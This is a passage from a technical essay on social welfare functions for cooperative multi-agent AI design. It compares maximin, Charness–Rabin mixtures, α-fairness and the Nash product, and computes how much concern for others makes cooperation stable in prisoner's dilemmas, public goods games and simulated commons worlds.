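the minimum, over agents i, of [δπᵢ + (1 − δ) · total welfare].

For Y with δ = 0.5, the common part is 9 and the extra part is 2, 2 or 5, so the worst case is 11, as in the table.

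Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, proves a more general result using a game based on Rawls's thought experiment. A planner designs a society, and an adversary then sets the planner's chances of becoming each of its n members. What the planner should maximise depends on how free the adversary is:

- If the adversary can choose any chances at all, the planner should maximise the minimum.
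- If every member must have the same chance, the planner should maximise the mean.
- If each member must have a chance of at least γ/n, the planner should maximise γ times the mean plus 1 − γ times the minimum.
- If the adversary has a fixed list of chances and decides only who gets which, the planner should maximise a generalised Gini function.

The last result holds because a weighted sum is lowest when the largest weight falls on the smallest payoff, the next largest on the next smallest, and so on. For X, the six ways of assigning the weights 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 give averages from 4.83 to 8.5, and the Gini score is the lowest, 4.83. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) obtains the same mixture of mean and minimum with a method from robust statistics, in which an analyst mostly trusts one set of weights but allows for some contamination by any other.

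Robust optimisation means choosing the option that does best in the worst case, and designers can use its standard algorithms here. δ can then be read as a measure of doubt about whose payoff deserves the most weight. In Charness and Rabin's version, an adversary can assign a share δ/(n(1 − δ) + δ) of the total weight to whichever agent it chooses. With δ = 0.5, that share is a quarter among three agents but only about a thousandth among 1,000, so the group-size problem recurs. If the objective uses the mean payoff instead of the total, the share is δ for any group size.

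This adversary is a mathematical device for choosing weights, and it makes no moves in the game. So an agent that maximises the worst case over weights isn't following a security strategy and need not expect its co-players to be hostile.

### Curved payoffs

The functions so far weight a payoff by its rank. α-fairness weights it by its size. The survey *Operational Research* (2023) credits it to Mo and Walrand in 2000. It passes each payoff through a curve that flattens as payoffs rise, then adds up the results:

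W = Σ πᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α), or Σ log πᵢ when α = 1.

At α = 0 this is the total payoff. At α = 1 it ranks outcomes by the Nash product, π₁ × π₂ × … × πₙ, which comes from John Nash's work on bargaining. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, report that engineers use this case widely in telecommunications. As α grows without limit, the objective approaches maximin. An extra unit of payoff counts in proportion to π^(−α), where π is the payoff of the agent who receives it. A unit given to an agent with a payoff of 1 therefore counts ten times as much as a unit given to an agent with a payoff of 10 when α = 1, and a hundred times as much when α = 2.

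The constant-elasticity form averages the curved payoffs and then reverses the curve:

[(1/n) Σ πᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α)).

It ranks outcomes exactly as α-fairness does, but its score is in units of payoff. Giving every agent a payoff equal to the score would be as good as the actual distribution. The economist Anthony Atkinson based a measure of income inequality on this idea in 1970.

| α | X: 1, 7, 12 | Y: 4, 4, 10 | Z: 4, 5, 6 |
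|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean) | 6.67 | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 (Nash product) | 4.38 | 5.43 | 4.93 |
| 2 | 2.45 | 5.00 | 4.86 |
| 3 | 1.71 | 4.71 | 4.80 |
| No limit (minimum) | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Y overtakes X at an α of about 0.45, and Z overtakes Y at about 2.55. *Fair Influence Maximization* (2020) proves that, beyond some exponent, the best option under such a function is also the leximin option.

A curved function also allows partial generosity, which Charness and Rabin's linear formula rules out in nearly every case. In Cox and Sadiraj's two-person game, both people start with $10 and gifts triple in value. A sender who maximises √(own payoff) + ½√(other's payoff) gives about $2.40, because each additional dollar given lowers the first term by more and raises the second by less.

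### Tests for a welfare function

Welfare economists compare such functions by the properties they satisfy. All the functions here are impartial, meaning the score stays the same if two agents swap payoffs. (An agent's full utility is not impartial when λ is below 1, because its own payoff counts extra.) The functions differ on other tests. A function passes the Pareto test if every Pareto improvement raises the score. The Pigou–Dalton transfer principle applies when payoff moves from a richer agent to a poorer one, keeping the total constant and narrowing the gap between them. The weak form requires that such a transfer not lower the score, and the strict form requires that it raise the score. All the functions below pass the weak form, so the table reports the strict one.

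| Function | Pareto | Strict Pigou–Dalton | Unaffected by one agent's units | Unaffected by bystanders | Zero or negative payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Yes | No | No | Yes | Allowed |
| Minimum | No | No | No | No | Allowed |
| Charness–Rabin term, 0 < δ < 1 | Yes | No (for three or more agents) | No | No | Allowed |
| Generalised Gini, positive weights that fall at every rank | Yes | Yes | No | No | Allowed |
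| Leximin | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Allowed |
| Nash product | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Must be positive |
| α-fairness, other α above 0 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Zero allowed only if α < 1 |

The payoff of a bystander, an agent who gets the same under every option, can change which option Charness and Rabin's term ranks higher. Suppose two agents can get either 4 each or 2 and 7, while a third gets 0 either way. With δ = 0.5, the term is higher for 2 and 7 (4.5 against 4). If the third agent instead gets 10 either way, the term is higher for 4 each (11 against 10.5).

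The Nash product is the only function in the table that solves the problem of mismatched units. Multiplying the co-player's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma by ten raises the product from 9 to 90 for mutual cooperation and from 1 to 10 for mutual defection, and leaves it at 0 for exploitation, so the order stays the same. But like rescaling, the Nash product also removes real differences in stakes.

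The product also depends heavily on where zero is set. A single payoff of 0 makes the whole product 0, so payoffs of 5 and 0 rank no higher than 0 and 0. In Cox and Sadiraj's first set of choices, where one person always gets nothing, all three options tie. Losses of 2 and 3 have the same product, 6, as gains of 2 and 3. Even when all payoffs are positive, adding 100 to every payoff in X, Y and Z moves X from last place to first. A designer who uses the product therefore has to choose a baseline, such as what each agent would get without an agreement, and measure gains from there.

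### For and against maximin

The simplest argument for giving the minimum some weight is that the total does not reflect how payoffs are distributed. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, describe a population in which half the people value three options at 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half value them at 0, 1/2 and 1. All three options have the same total, but the minimum and the Nash product are both highest for the second.

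The minimum also requires less information. As Endriss points out, it depends only on who is worse off than whom, so applying the same order-preserving rescaling to everyone's payoffs leaves its ranking unchanged. A designer who can tell which of two users is worse off, but not by how much, can still use it. The same is true of leximin.

Rawls's thought experiment supports maximin less than it may seem to. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) kept the thought experiment but had people maximise expected value, which favours the average. By Cousins's result, the chooser maximises the minimum if they treat every assignment of probabilities to places in society as possible, and the average if they treat each place as equally likely.

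The minimum depends only on the worst-off agent's payoff. Leximin considers the other agents' payoffs only to break ties, so it still ranks payoffs of 1.01 for each of three agents above payoffs of 1, 100 and 100.

This absolute priority does the most harm when the worst-off agent is hard to help. Echenique and colleagues give the example of two patients who need the same ventilator. Suppose their chances of survival without it are 10% and 50%, and the ventilator doubles the chance of whoever gets it. Giving it to the weaker patient leads to chances of 20% and 50%, and giving it to the stronger leads to 10% and 100%. Maximising the minimum means treating the weaker patient, although this results in 0.4 fewer expected survivors. If there are many patients and too few ventilators for all the weak ones, someone always stays at 10%, so the minimum is the same for every allocation.

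The problem also appears in budgets. Course notes from Pomona College, *Criticisms of Williams*, describe someone using the maximin rule to choose between spending slightly more on health care and slightly more on education. Dying for lack of care is worse than being ignorant for lack of schooling, so the person would choose health care in this case and in nearly every similar one that followed.

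A mixed weight prevents this by capping the loss that a gain to the worst-off agent can justify. Under Charness and Rabin's social term, a gain of 1 to the worst-off agent justifies a combined loss to the others of at most 1/(1 − δ), which is 2 when δ = 0.5 and 10 when δ = 0.9. In the ventilator case, the weaker patient gets the ventilator only if δ is above 0.8. A generalised Gini function has a similar cap, equal to the ratio between its largest and smallest weights. α-fairness has no fixed cap, because the weight on a payoff grows without limit as the payoff approaches zero. Under the Nash product, a rise from 0.001 to 0.002 counts the same as another agent's rise from 10 to 20, and the two patients rank equally because the ventilator doubles either one's chance.

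Another reply is to switch rules when helping becomes too expensive. Chen and Hooker describe a function by Hooker and Williams that has a threshold Δ:

W = (n − 1)Δ + Σ max(πᵢ − Δ, lowest payoff).

For two agents, only the minimum matters when their payoffs are within Δ of each other, and only the total matters when they are further apart. Δ is in units of payoff, which may make it easier to choose than α. With Δ = 3, the scores for X, Y and Z are 20, 21 and 18. However, any agent within Δ of the lowest payoff is counted as having that payoff, so Z would score the same if its 5 and 6 were as low as its lowest payoff. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2020) corrects this by combining the total with leximin instead of the minimum.

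Echenique and colleagues let the weight on the minimum depend on how well the group is doing. Their model follows medical practice, in which doctors normally give priority to the sickest but in emergencies try to save the most lives, as New York's 2015 ventilator guidelines specified. In the simplest version, payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the weight on the minimum equals the level of welfare itself. Since welfare then appears on both sides of its own definition, they solve for the value that is consistent:

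v = (1 − v) · mean + v · minimum, so v = mean / (1 + mean − minimum).

For the two patients above, this gives 0.38 if the stronger one gets the ventilator and 0.30 if the weaker one does. But the paper also describes crises in which governments gave more priority to the worst off, as when Indonesia directed scholarships to its poorest students during the 1997 financial crisis. The framework allows either approach, so the designer still has to decide whether hard times call for more or less concern for the worst off.

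### What people want from an assistant

The experiments in the previous section mostly asked people to divide money that was partly their own. In *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020) asked what someone with no stake in the outcome should do for two people who want different things, which is closer to the question a designer faces. They showed each of 173 online participants 20 tables. Each table listed four drinks and how much two hotel guests would enjoy each one, and the participant chose one drink to serve to both. They then estimated which of four aims best described each person's choices: maximizing the highest single payoff, maximizing the total, maximizing the minimum, or equality.

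| Who decides, and for whom | Participants | Minimum | Total | Highest payoff | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, as manager | 36 | 83% | 3% | 8% | 6% |
| A robot | 35 | 63% | 17% | 14% | 6% |
| A robot, for friends | 35 | 83% | 9% | 9% | 0% |
| A robot, for strangers | 34 | 71% | 6% | 18% | 6% |
| A manager, with the participant as one of the guests | 33 | 48% | 18% | 27% | 6% |

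Maximin was the most common pattern in every condition, and the differences between conditions were not statistically significant. Fewer people followed maximin in the last condition, where participants did not know which guest they were, although Rawls's argument would lead one to expect more caution there. One participant explained that "one of us might as well be very happy".

Some participants served two or three drinks in a row. When Gates and colleagues added up each guest's enjoyment over all the drinks, maximin best described 87% of participants who served two drinks and 71% of those who served three. When they analysed each drink separately, it best described between 38% and 62%. People seem to have been willing to let one guest do badly on one drink if each guest did well over all the drinks.

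These results support giving the minimum a large weight, but they do not show that people want pure maximin. In one table, the drink with the highest minimum gave the guests 5 and 8, and the drink with the highest total gave them 4 and 11. Choosing the first raises the minimum by 1 and lowers the total by 2, so anyone with δ above 2/3 would also choose it. Every payoff was positive and no pair added up to more than 16, so nobody had to decide whether to help the worst-off guest at the expense of a very large loss in total. The study also left out the Nash product, which would favour 4 and 11 in that table.

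*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) tested whether people's choices match the product of the groups' benefits or their total. Participants chose the best compromise among three health-policy proposals affecting three groups of equal size. In one scenario, the proposals would cut the cost of a medical visit for the three groups by $51, $1 and $1; by $1, $101 and $101; or by $51 each. The second proposal has the highest total, and the third has the highest product. Across four ways of presenting the numbers, with 216 responses to each, 54% to 76% of responses agreed with the product when the two rules disagreed, and 11% to 18% agreed with the total. Support for the product was weakest when people saw numbers without charts.

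Maximin also favours 51 each in that scenario, so the popularity of that option alone does not distinguish support for the product from support for maximin. Moore and colleagues compared those two rules and again found a strong preference for the product. They also found that the choice of rule often makes no difference. The total and the product disagreed in 17% of scenarios with outcomes drawn at random between 1 and 101, and in 15%, 1% and 0.7% of cases in three existing data sets.

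Other experiments found more support for maximising the total than the minimum. Moore and colleagues cite two, one by Bruner and one by Frohlich and colleagues. Gates and colleagues report that participants in the second preferred to maximise average income subject to a floor that nobody could fall below. Such a floor fits much of the evidence because it protects the worst off without giving them unlimited priority. Echenique and colleagues include a function that maximises the minimum until everyone reaches a set floor, then maximises the total. With a floor of 3, it chooses Y.

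## How much concern for others makes cooperation stable

The smallest λ that makes cooperation stable depends on the game, whichever welfare function the designer chooses. It is easiest to calculate when all agents have the same utility function and know that they do.

Charness and Rabin define a social-welfare equilibrium of a game as a Nash equilibrium of a modified game. The modified game has the same players and strategies, but each player's payoff is replaced with their utility V, using the same λ and δ for everyone. When λ = 0, a social-welfare equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the original game. Despite the name, welfare in a social-welfare equilibrium can be low.

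Every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one Nash equilibrium if the players may randomise. This still holds when utilities replace payoffs, because only the numbers in the table change. Charness and Rabin rely on V being continuous, which it is because the minimum has a kink where two payoffs cross but no jump. The existence of an equilibrium does not show whether the agents cooperate in it.

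### The prisoner's dilemma in full

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent's utilities are:

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 + 3λ(1 − δ) |
| Agent defects, co-player cooperates | 5 − 5λδ |
| Agent cooperates, co-player defects | 5λ(1 − δ) |
| Both defect | 1 + λ(1 − δ) |

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if the first line is at least as high as the second. That gives 3λ + 2λδ ≥ 2, or

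λ ≥ 2/(3 + 2δ).

Mutual defection stops being an equilibrium if the third line is higher than the fourth, which requires

λ(1 − δ) > 1/4.

The two conditions are independent, so there are four possible results. One example of each:

| λ | δ | Both cooperate | Defect against a cooperator | Cooperate against a defector | Both defect | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | Both defect |
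| 0.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | One cooperates, the other defects |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.1 | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 4.2 | 3 | 2 | 1.4 | Both cooperate |

In the last row, cooperation is dominant, meaning it is the best choice whatever the co-player does. The third row is a stag hunt. In the second row, each agent wants to do the opposite of the other, which makes the game Chicken. One agent can then steadily exploit the other in equilibrium, even though both are equally considerate. The exploited agent gets 0 but has no wish to change, because defecting would gain it 1 and cost the other 4.

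Raising δ therefore makes mutual cooperation easier to sustain but mutual defection harder to remove. At δ = 0, mutual cooperation needs a λ of 2/3. Under pure maximin (δ = 1) it needs only 0.4, because defecting against a cooperator lowers the minimum from 3 to 0 but the total only from 6 to 5. But pure maximin never removes mutual defection. Cooperating against a defector lowers both the minimum and the agent's own payoff from 1 to 0, and although it raises the total from 2 to 5, the total has no weight at δ = 1. Any δ of 3/4 or more leaves mutual defection in place, even for an agent with λ = 1. The boundaries of the four regions cross at λ = δ = 0.5, which is why an agent with those weights was indifferent whatever the other player did. For these payoffs, that point also marks the lowest λ at which cooperation becomes dominant.

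The same algebra works for any prisoner's dilemma. Write T for the temptation payoff from defecting against a cooperator, R for the reward from mutual cooperation, P for the punishment of mutual defection, and S for the "sucker's" payoff of a lone cooperator. The conditions become

λ ≥ (T − R) / [(R − S) + δ(T − R)] and λ(1 − δ) > (P − S)/(T − P).

The first compares the gain from defecting with the harm defecting does to others. The second compares what a lone cooperator loses by cooperating with what the defector gains from that cooperation.

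*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) analyses a version in which each agent has its own weight on the other's payoff and no term for the minimum payoff. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if both weights are high enough. One considerate agent is not enough, since the other would still defect.

Some games keep a bad equilibrium at every λ and δ. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, the bad equilibrium is for both agents to hunt hare. An agent that switches to stag alone lowers its own payoff from 3 to 0, the minimum from 3 to 0 and the total from 6 to 3, so every term of V falls. Concern for others can remove the incentive to exploit a cooperator, but the stag hunt has no such incentive.

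### Selfishness levels

Before building agents for a game, a designer may want to know how much concern for others it requires. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add *a* times total welfare to each player's payoff. They define the game's selfishness level as the smallest *a* at which some equilibrium in which no player randomises has the highest possible total welfare. A high level means that players need a lot of concern for others for such an equilibrium to exist. Dividing Apt and Schäfer's utility by 1 + *a* gives Charness and Rabin's utility with δ = 0 and λ = *a*/(1 + *a*).

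The selfishness level depends on the ways one player could gain by leaving the outcome with the highest total. Each such move has an appeal factor, Apt and Schäfer's term for the player's gain divided by the resulting fall in the total. The level is the largest appeal factor. If several outcomes tie for the highest total, the level comes from the one whose largest appeal factor is smallest, excluding any from which a player would gain by moving to another of the tied outcomes. In the running prisoner's dilemma, defecting gains the player 2 and lowers the pair's total by 1, so the level is 2 and λ is 2/3, as before.

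| Game | Selfishness level | Equivalent λ at δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (5, 3, 1, 0) | 2 | 2/3 |
| n-player prisoner's dilemma: cooperating costs c and gives b to each other player | c / (b(n − 1) − c) | c / (b(n − 1)) |
| Public goods: contributions grow by a factor m, then all n players share them equally (m < n) | (1 − m/n) / (m − 1) | (n − m) / (m(n − 1)) |
| Tragedy of the commons | Infinite | 1 |

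Apt and Schäfer conclude from the second row that the dilemma gets less acute as players join. That holds in their model because each cooperator gives every other player the full b and the players care about the sum of payoffs. With b = 2 and c = 1, the required λ falls from 1/2 for two players to 1/18 for ten. If the objective uses the mean instead, the required λ falls only from 2/3 to 0.37. In the public goods game, the total benefit of a contribution doesn't grow with the group, and the required λ rises with n. With m = 2, it is 1/3 for four players and almost 1/2 for a hundred.

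Concern for the minimum payoff is poor at sustaining cooperation in large public goods games. If everyone contributes and one player then withholds 1, that player gains 1 − m/n and each of the others loses only m/n, so the minimum barely falls. Under pure maximin, full contribution is therefore an equilibrium only if λ is at least 1 − m/n. For a hundred players and m = 2, that is 0.98, about twice the λ needed with concern for the total. So maximin's advantage in the two-player prisoner's dilemma comes from the harm falling on one victim, and concern for the total deters defection better when many players each lose a little.

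Even when a game's selfishness level is infinite, agents can come close to the best total welfare with λ well below 1. In Apt and Schäfer's tragedy of the commons, each player takes a share x of a resource and gets x times the fraction left unused. Total welfare is highest when the players together take half. If one player then takes a small extra amount ε, it gains roughly in proportion to ε, while the total falls by only ε². The ratio of gain to loss grows without limit as ε shrinks, so only λ = 1 makes the exact optimum stable. But with ten players, the equilibrium yields 33% of the best possible total if they are selfish and 92% if λ = 0.5.

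### Stable, or certain?

A selfishness level guarantees only that at least one good equilibrium exists. Apt and Schäfer considered requiring every equilibrium to be good, but found that this often makes the level infinite. Suppose two players get 1 each if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is an equilibrium however much they care about each other, since neither can improve the outcome by switching alone. This is a fair reason to reject the stricter requirement if the aim is to measure selfishness, because the players have no conflict of interest. But someone deploying the agents still faces the risk that both will choose B.

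Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, set a stricter test, under which cooperation must be dominant. Their agents don't care about each other. They sign a contract to keep a share s of their own rewards and divide the rest equally among their co-players, which creates the same incentives. The largest s that makes cooperation dominant is the game's symmetrical self-interest level. For the running prisoner's dilemma it is 0.6, the point at which 60% of the temptation payoff of 5 equals the 3 from mutual cooperation. For their own version, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, it is 3/4. To convert to Charness and Rabin's terms with δ = 0, compare the weight on one co-player with the weight on oneself:

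λ = (1 − s) / ((n − 1)s).

At s = 0.6 with two agents, this is again 2/3.

Willis and colleagues define a social dilemma as a game where cooperating always raises welfare, and note that the prisoner's dilemma no longer qualifies if welfare means the lowest payoff. Apt and Schäfer leave maximin welfare for future research. In the prisoner's dilemma, pure maximin meets their test at a lower λ than total welfare does, but it can never meet the stricter test.

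Contracts can also reduce how much agents need to share by specifying who receives each share. Willis and colleagues describe three agents in a ring, where defecting gains an agent 1 and cooperating gives 3 to the next agent along. Under equal sharing, each agent may keep only 3/5 of its rewards. If each instead gives a share only to the agent whose choice affects it, it may keep 3/4. In both cases, an agent's stake in itself is three times its stake in the neighbour it can help, which is the ratio that matters. Agents keep more under the second arrangement because they no longer give a share to the third agent, whose choice doesn't affect them. This matters more when agents share real money than when a designer simply writes concern for others into their utility.

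### Thresholds on log payoffs

Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, replace total welfare with the sum of log payoffs, which ranks outcomes by the Nash product. In a two-player game each agent maximises

log(own payoff) + w · log(co-player's payoff),

and the game's altruism level is the smallest w at which mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Against a cooperator, an agent gets (1 + w) log R by cooperating and log T + w log S by defecting. Cooperating is at least as good when w(log R − log S) ≥ log T − log R, so the threshold is

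w = (log T − log R) / (log R − log S).

If T is no higher than R, as in the stag hunt, there is no temptation to defect, so the level is 0. The level is at most 1 only if TS does not exceed R², meaning that the Nash product of exploitation is no higher than that of mutual cooperation.

The formula works only with positive payoffs, so S cannot be 0. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.5, the threshold is log(5/3)/log 6, or about 0.29. Without the logs, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(3 − 0.5) = 0.8, the λ that Charness and Rabin's formula requires at δ = 0.

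The two weights apply to different scales, so the smaller one doesn't mean that agents with log payoffs need only a third as much concern for each other. The logarithm already accounts for much of the concern for an exploited partner. When both agents have 3, an agent with w = 0.29 values an extra unit for its co-player at 0.29 of a unit for itself. When it has 5 and the co-player has 0.5, it values the co-player's extra unit nearly three times as much as its own, because a log payoff rises ten times faster at 0.5 than at 5.

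As with the Nash product, the result also depends on where the designer sets the zero point for payoffs. Lowering S to 0.01 cuts the log threshold to 0.09, while the linear threshold falls only to 0.67. Adding 100 to every payoff raises the log threshold to 0.78 and leaves the linear threshold at 0.8. Xu and colleagues' general definition subtracts the lowest payoff in the game before taking logs. In a prisoner's dilemma, this would make S equal to 0, where the log is undefined. Their theorem avoids this by omitting the subtraction and assuming all payoffs are positive.

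Nor does the theorem cover whether mutual defection survives. By the same method, it stops being an equilibrium when w exceeds

(log P − log S) / (log T − log P),

which is 0.43 when S is 0.5. Between 0.29 and 0.43, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equilibria. When S is 0.01 the figure is 2.9, so even agents that give each other's log payoffs equal weight can remain stuck in mutual defection. Near zero, then, log payoffs act much like the minimum. They make exploiting a cooperator very unattractive, and they make it equally unattractive to be the first to cooperate.

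### Thresholds in simulated worlds

No one can write out the payoff table of Harvest or Cleanup, because a strategy in these games is a whole policy for moving, eating and cleaning. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, therefore estimate the threshold by training agents. They start with one agent and add others until the world is full, with each agent learning from its own rewards. In Harvest, up to four agents do well, but five to seven strip the patches bare. They then introduce reward sharing and lower s in steps, training for 9,000 episodes at each step. Their estimate is the largest s at which the group's total reward is not statistically worse than the best they measured. Starting from selfish policies makes this a demanding test, because the agents have to escape a bad equilibrium.

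| Game | Agents | Largest share agents can keep | Equivalent λ at δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 0.29 to 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.40 |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0.25 to 0.29 | 0.40 to 0.50 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | Not a social dilemma | – |

In Commons Harvest, average total reward rose abruptly, from 295 when agents kept 0.33 of their rewards to 540 when they kept 0.29. The Clean Up estimate is less certain. Across five training runs, total reward averaged 4,173 at 0.29 and 4,613 at 0.25, a difference with a p-value of 0.06. Willis and colleagues used a significance cutoff of 0.1. With the more common 0.05, the estimate would have been the same as for Commons Harvest.

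These numbers measure what the learning algorithm can achieve, which may be less than the game allows. Seven agents in Commons Harvest never matched the total that a single agent collected alone, even when all seven shared their rewards equally. Agents also need less concern for others to reach cooperation from a neutral start than to get out of established selfishness. When training began from policies with no experience of other agents, the groups learned to cooperate while keeping slightly more of their own rewards than the estimated share, though they learned more slowly.

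In Externality Mushrooms, agents can eat red mushrooms, worth 1 to the eater, or green ones, worth 2 divided among everyone. Eating one makes more of the same colour grow. Reward sharing brought no improvement, and the total reward was highest when one of the five agents followed a selfish policy. Eating green mushrooms benefits even a selfish agent in the long run, because the others later eat the new ones and share the reward. Agents trained without the gradual build-up didn't learn this and ate red ones almost exclusively. This failure to learn caused their poor results, which looked like a social dilemma but would not have been fixed by greater concern for others.

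In one Clean Up run, an agent became a full-time cleaner and harvested no apples, but it still received a share of the other agents' apples under the contract. If a designer instead builds concern for others into the agents' utility functions, the training signal is the same, but no apples are transferred and the cleaner's own payoff is 0.

### Agents that are almost aligned

Even if a modest λ can be enough, agents whose goals nearly match can still do badly. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example. Two agents each provide one part of a service and choose that part's quality, from 0 to 7. The service's quality, q, is the lower of the two choices, and people want q to be high. Each agent's payoff is q plus a bonus of 4 if its own part is the weaker one, or 2 if the parts are equal.

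If both choose 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10, and the other gets 6. The other then gains by going to 5, and so on. At every step, undercutting costs 1 in quality and gains 2 in bonus. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, and Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that typical learning algorithms, which consider only the learner's own utility, would end up there. Each agent's payoff is always within 4 of what people want, and a longer scale of qualities can make the bonus arbitrarily small relative to the stakes.

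This is a version of a known game, the Traveler's Dilemma, and Apt and Schäfer's formula gives it a selfishness level of only 1/2. The full Charness–Rabin condition is easy to work out. Undercutting from 7 to 6 gains the agent 1, lowers the total from 18 to 16 and lowers the minimum from 9 to 6, so it stops paying once

λ ≥ 1/(3 + δ).

A λ of 1/3 is therefore enough for any δ. But the same calculation applies at every level of quality, so all eight matched choices, from 7 and 7 down to 0 and 0, are now equilibria. If one agent alone raises its quality from 0, the service doesn't improve, and that agent loses its bonus of 2 to the other, which leaves the total unchanged and lowers the minimum. Agents that start at high quality will stay there, but if they have already undercut each other down to 0, adding concern for others gives neither a reason to raise its quality.

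### Bargains among caring agents

Agents that can make binding agreements can escape this by moving to 7 together. But when they bargain, concern for others may lead them to accept deals that lower their own payoffs. *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* gives the example of two parents deciding whether to split the cost of a toy that is worth 10 to their child and costs each parent 9. Each parent values the child's payoff as much as their own and gives the other parent's no weight, so both count the purchase as 10 − 9 = +1 and agree to it. The total payoff changes by 10 − 9 − 9 = −8, because each parent ignored the other's loss.

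Selfish agents would never all accept such a deal, so here more caring makes the result worse. The primer shows that the problem has limits. If nobody cares more about another agent than about themselves, a trade between two agents that affects no one else always raises the total when both accept it. With more agents, an accepted deal can lower the total only if at least two of them lose personally. A single party who gives everyone's payoff equal weight can prevent this by refusing the deal. Whether more caring improves bargains on average depends on which deals come up. The primer guesses that it does but leaves the question open.

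Charness–Rabin agents can break the condition for two-agent trades. An agent that is ahead gives its co-player's payoff more weight than its own when λ exceeds 1/(1 + δ). At λ = δ = 0.9, it would give up 10 so that a much poorer co-player gains 3, and the co-player would accept. The total falls by 7, but the minimum rises, and the agent's objective favours raising the minimum when δ is 0.9.

They avoid the parents' mistake, though, as long as they all use the same δ and count the same agents. If a deal lowers the social score (the part of V in square brackets), at least one agent's payoff must have fallen. For that agent, neither part of V improves and at least one gets worse, so it refuses the deal. This holds even if the agents have different values of λ. The parents fail the condition because each scores the family differently. If a designer makes each agent care about its own favourite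 partner, the agents lose this protection, however much they care.

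## When to take the minimum: each step, each episode or on average

Charness and Rabin's formula scores an outcome with known payoffs. When the outcome depends on chance, a designer must also choose whether the agent scores each possible outcome and averages the scores, or averages each agent's payoff and scores the averages. The two methods give the same number for total welfare, but they can lead to opposite choices when the score is the worst-off agent's payoff.

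Suppose two agents can either toss a fair coin, with 10 for the winner and 0 for the loser, or take 4 each.

| | Coin toss | 4 each |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs if heads | 10, 0 | 4, 4 |
| Payoffs if tails | 0, 10 | 4, 4 |
| Average payoffs | 5, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Total welfare, in either order | 10 | 8 |
| Expected minimum | 0 | 4 |
| Minimum of expectations | 5 | 4 |

The expected minimum is higher for 4 each, while the minimum of expectations is higher for the coin. The expected minimum is never higher than the minimum of expectations. In every outcome the lowest payoff is at most any given agent's payoff, so the average lowest payoff is at most that agent's average. The two measures are equal when the same agent is worst off in every outcome.

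So the value of δ alone doesn't determine what an agent will do. The social part of Charness and Rabin's formula ranks 4 each above the coin for any δ above 1/3 when it is applied to each outcome, but ranks the coin first at every δ when it is applied to the averages.

### Fair chances or fair outcomes

Economists have argued about this choice since the 1960s. Harsanyi's theorem, the axiomatic argument for summing utilities, assumes that the individuals and the planner all follow expected utility, and that the planner is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is.

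Under the independence axiom of expected utility theory, mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change their ranking. A lottery between two equally good options is therefore exactly as good as either one.

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected to requiring a social planner to follow expected utility theory. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, describe his example. A government has one indivisible good and two identical people. Giving the good to one person is as good as giving it to the other. The independence axiom then implies that tossing a coin is no better than handing the good to one of them. But many people would prefer the coin toss, because it gives both a fair chance.

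If the good is worth 10, the minimum of expectations is 0 when one person gets it for certain and 5 when a coin decides, so it favours the coin, as Diamond does. The expected minimum is 0 either way. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009) notes that any criterion that depends only on the final distribution is indifferent here, so Diamond's objection applies to the expected minimum as much as to the sum.

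| Objective | Planner follows expected utility | Planner accepts whatever raises everyone's expected payoff | Responds to inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | Yes | Yes | No |
| Minimum of expectations | No | Yes | In chances |
| Expected minimum | Yes | No | In outcomes |

Anyone who wants to give weight to equality must drop one of the two requirements on the planner. Fleurbaey thinks dropping expected utility is the worse choice, and gives the example of a change in climate that will either help high latitudes and harm low ones or do the reverse. Both outcomes make the distribution much worse, but if nobody's expected payoff falls, the change is harmless by a criterion based on expectations. The coin toss has the same flaw, since either result leaves payoffs of 10 and 0, which a maximin objective ranks below 4 each. An observer who shared the planner's values and knew how the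 coin would fall would advise against tossing it. The planner can work out that advice without knowing the result, and Fleurbaey argues that the planner should follow it.

The expected minimum also has an awkward consequence, since it rejects the coin even though both agents expect more from it. Fleurbaey replies that the agents agree only because they don't know how the coin will land. If they knew, one of them would object, and economists normally give people's informed preferences priority over their uninformed ones. This reply seems right for a single toss but is less convincing if the same two agents will toss many coins.

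### Would the planner toss again?

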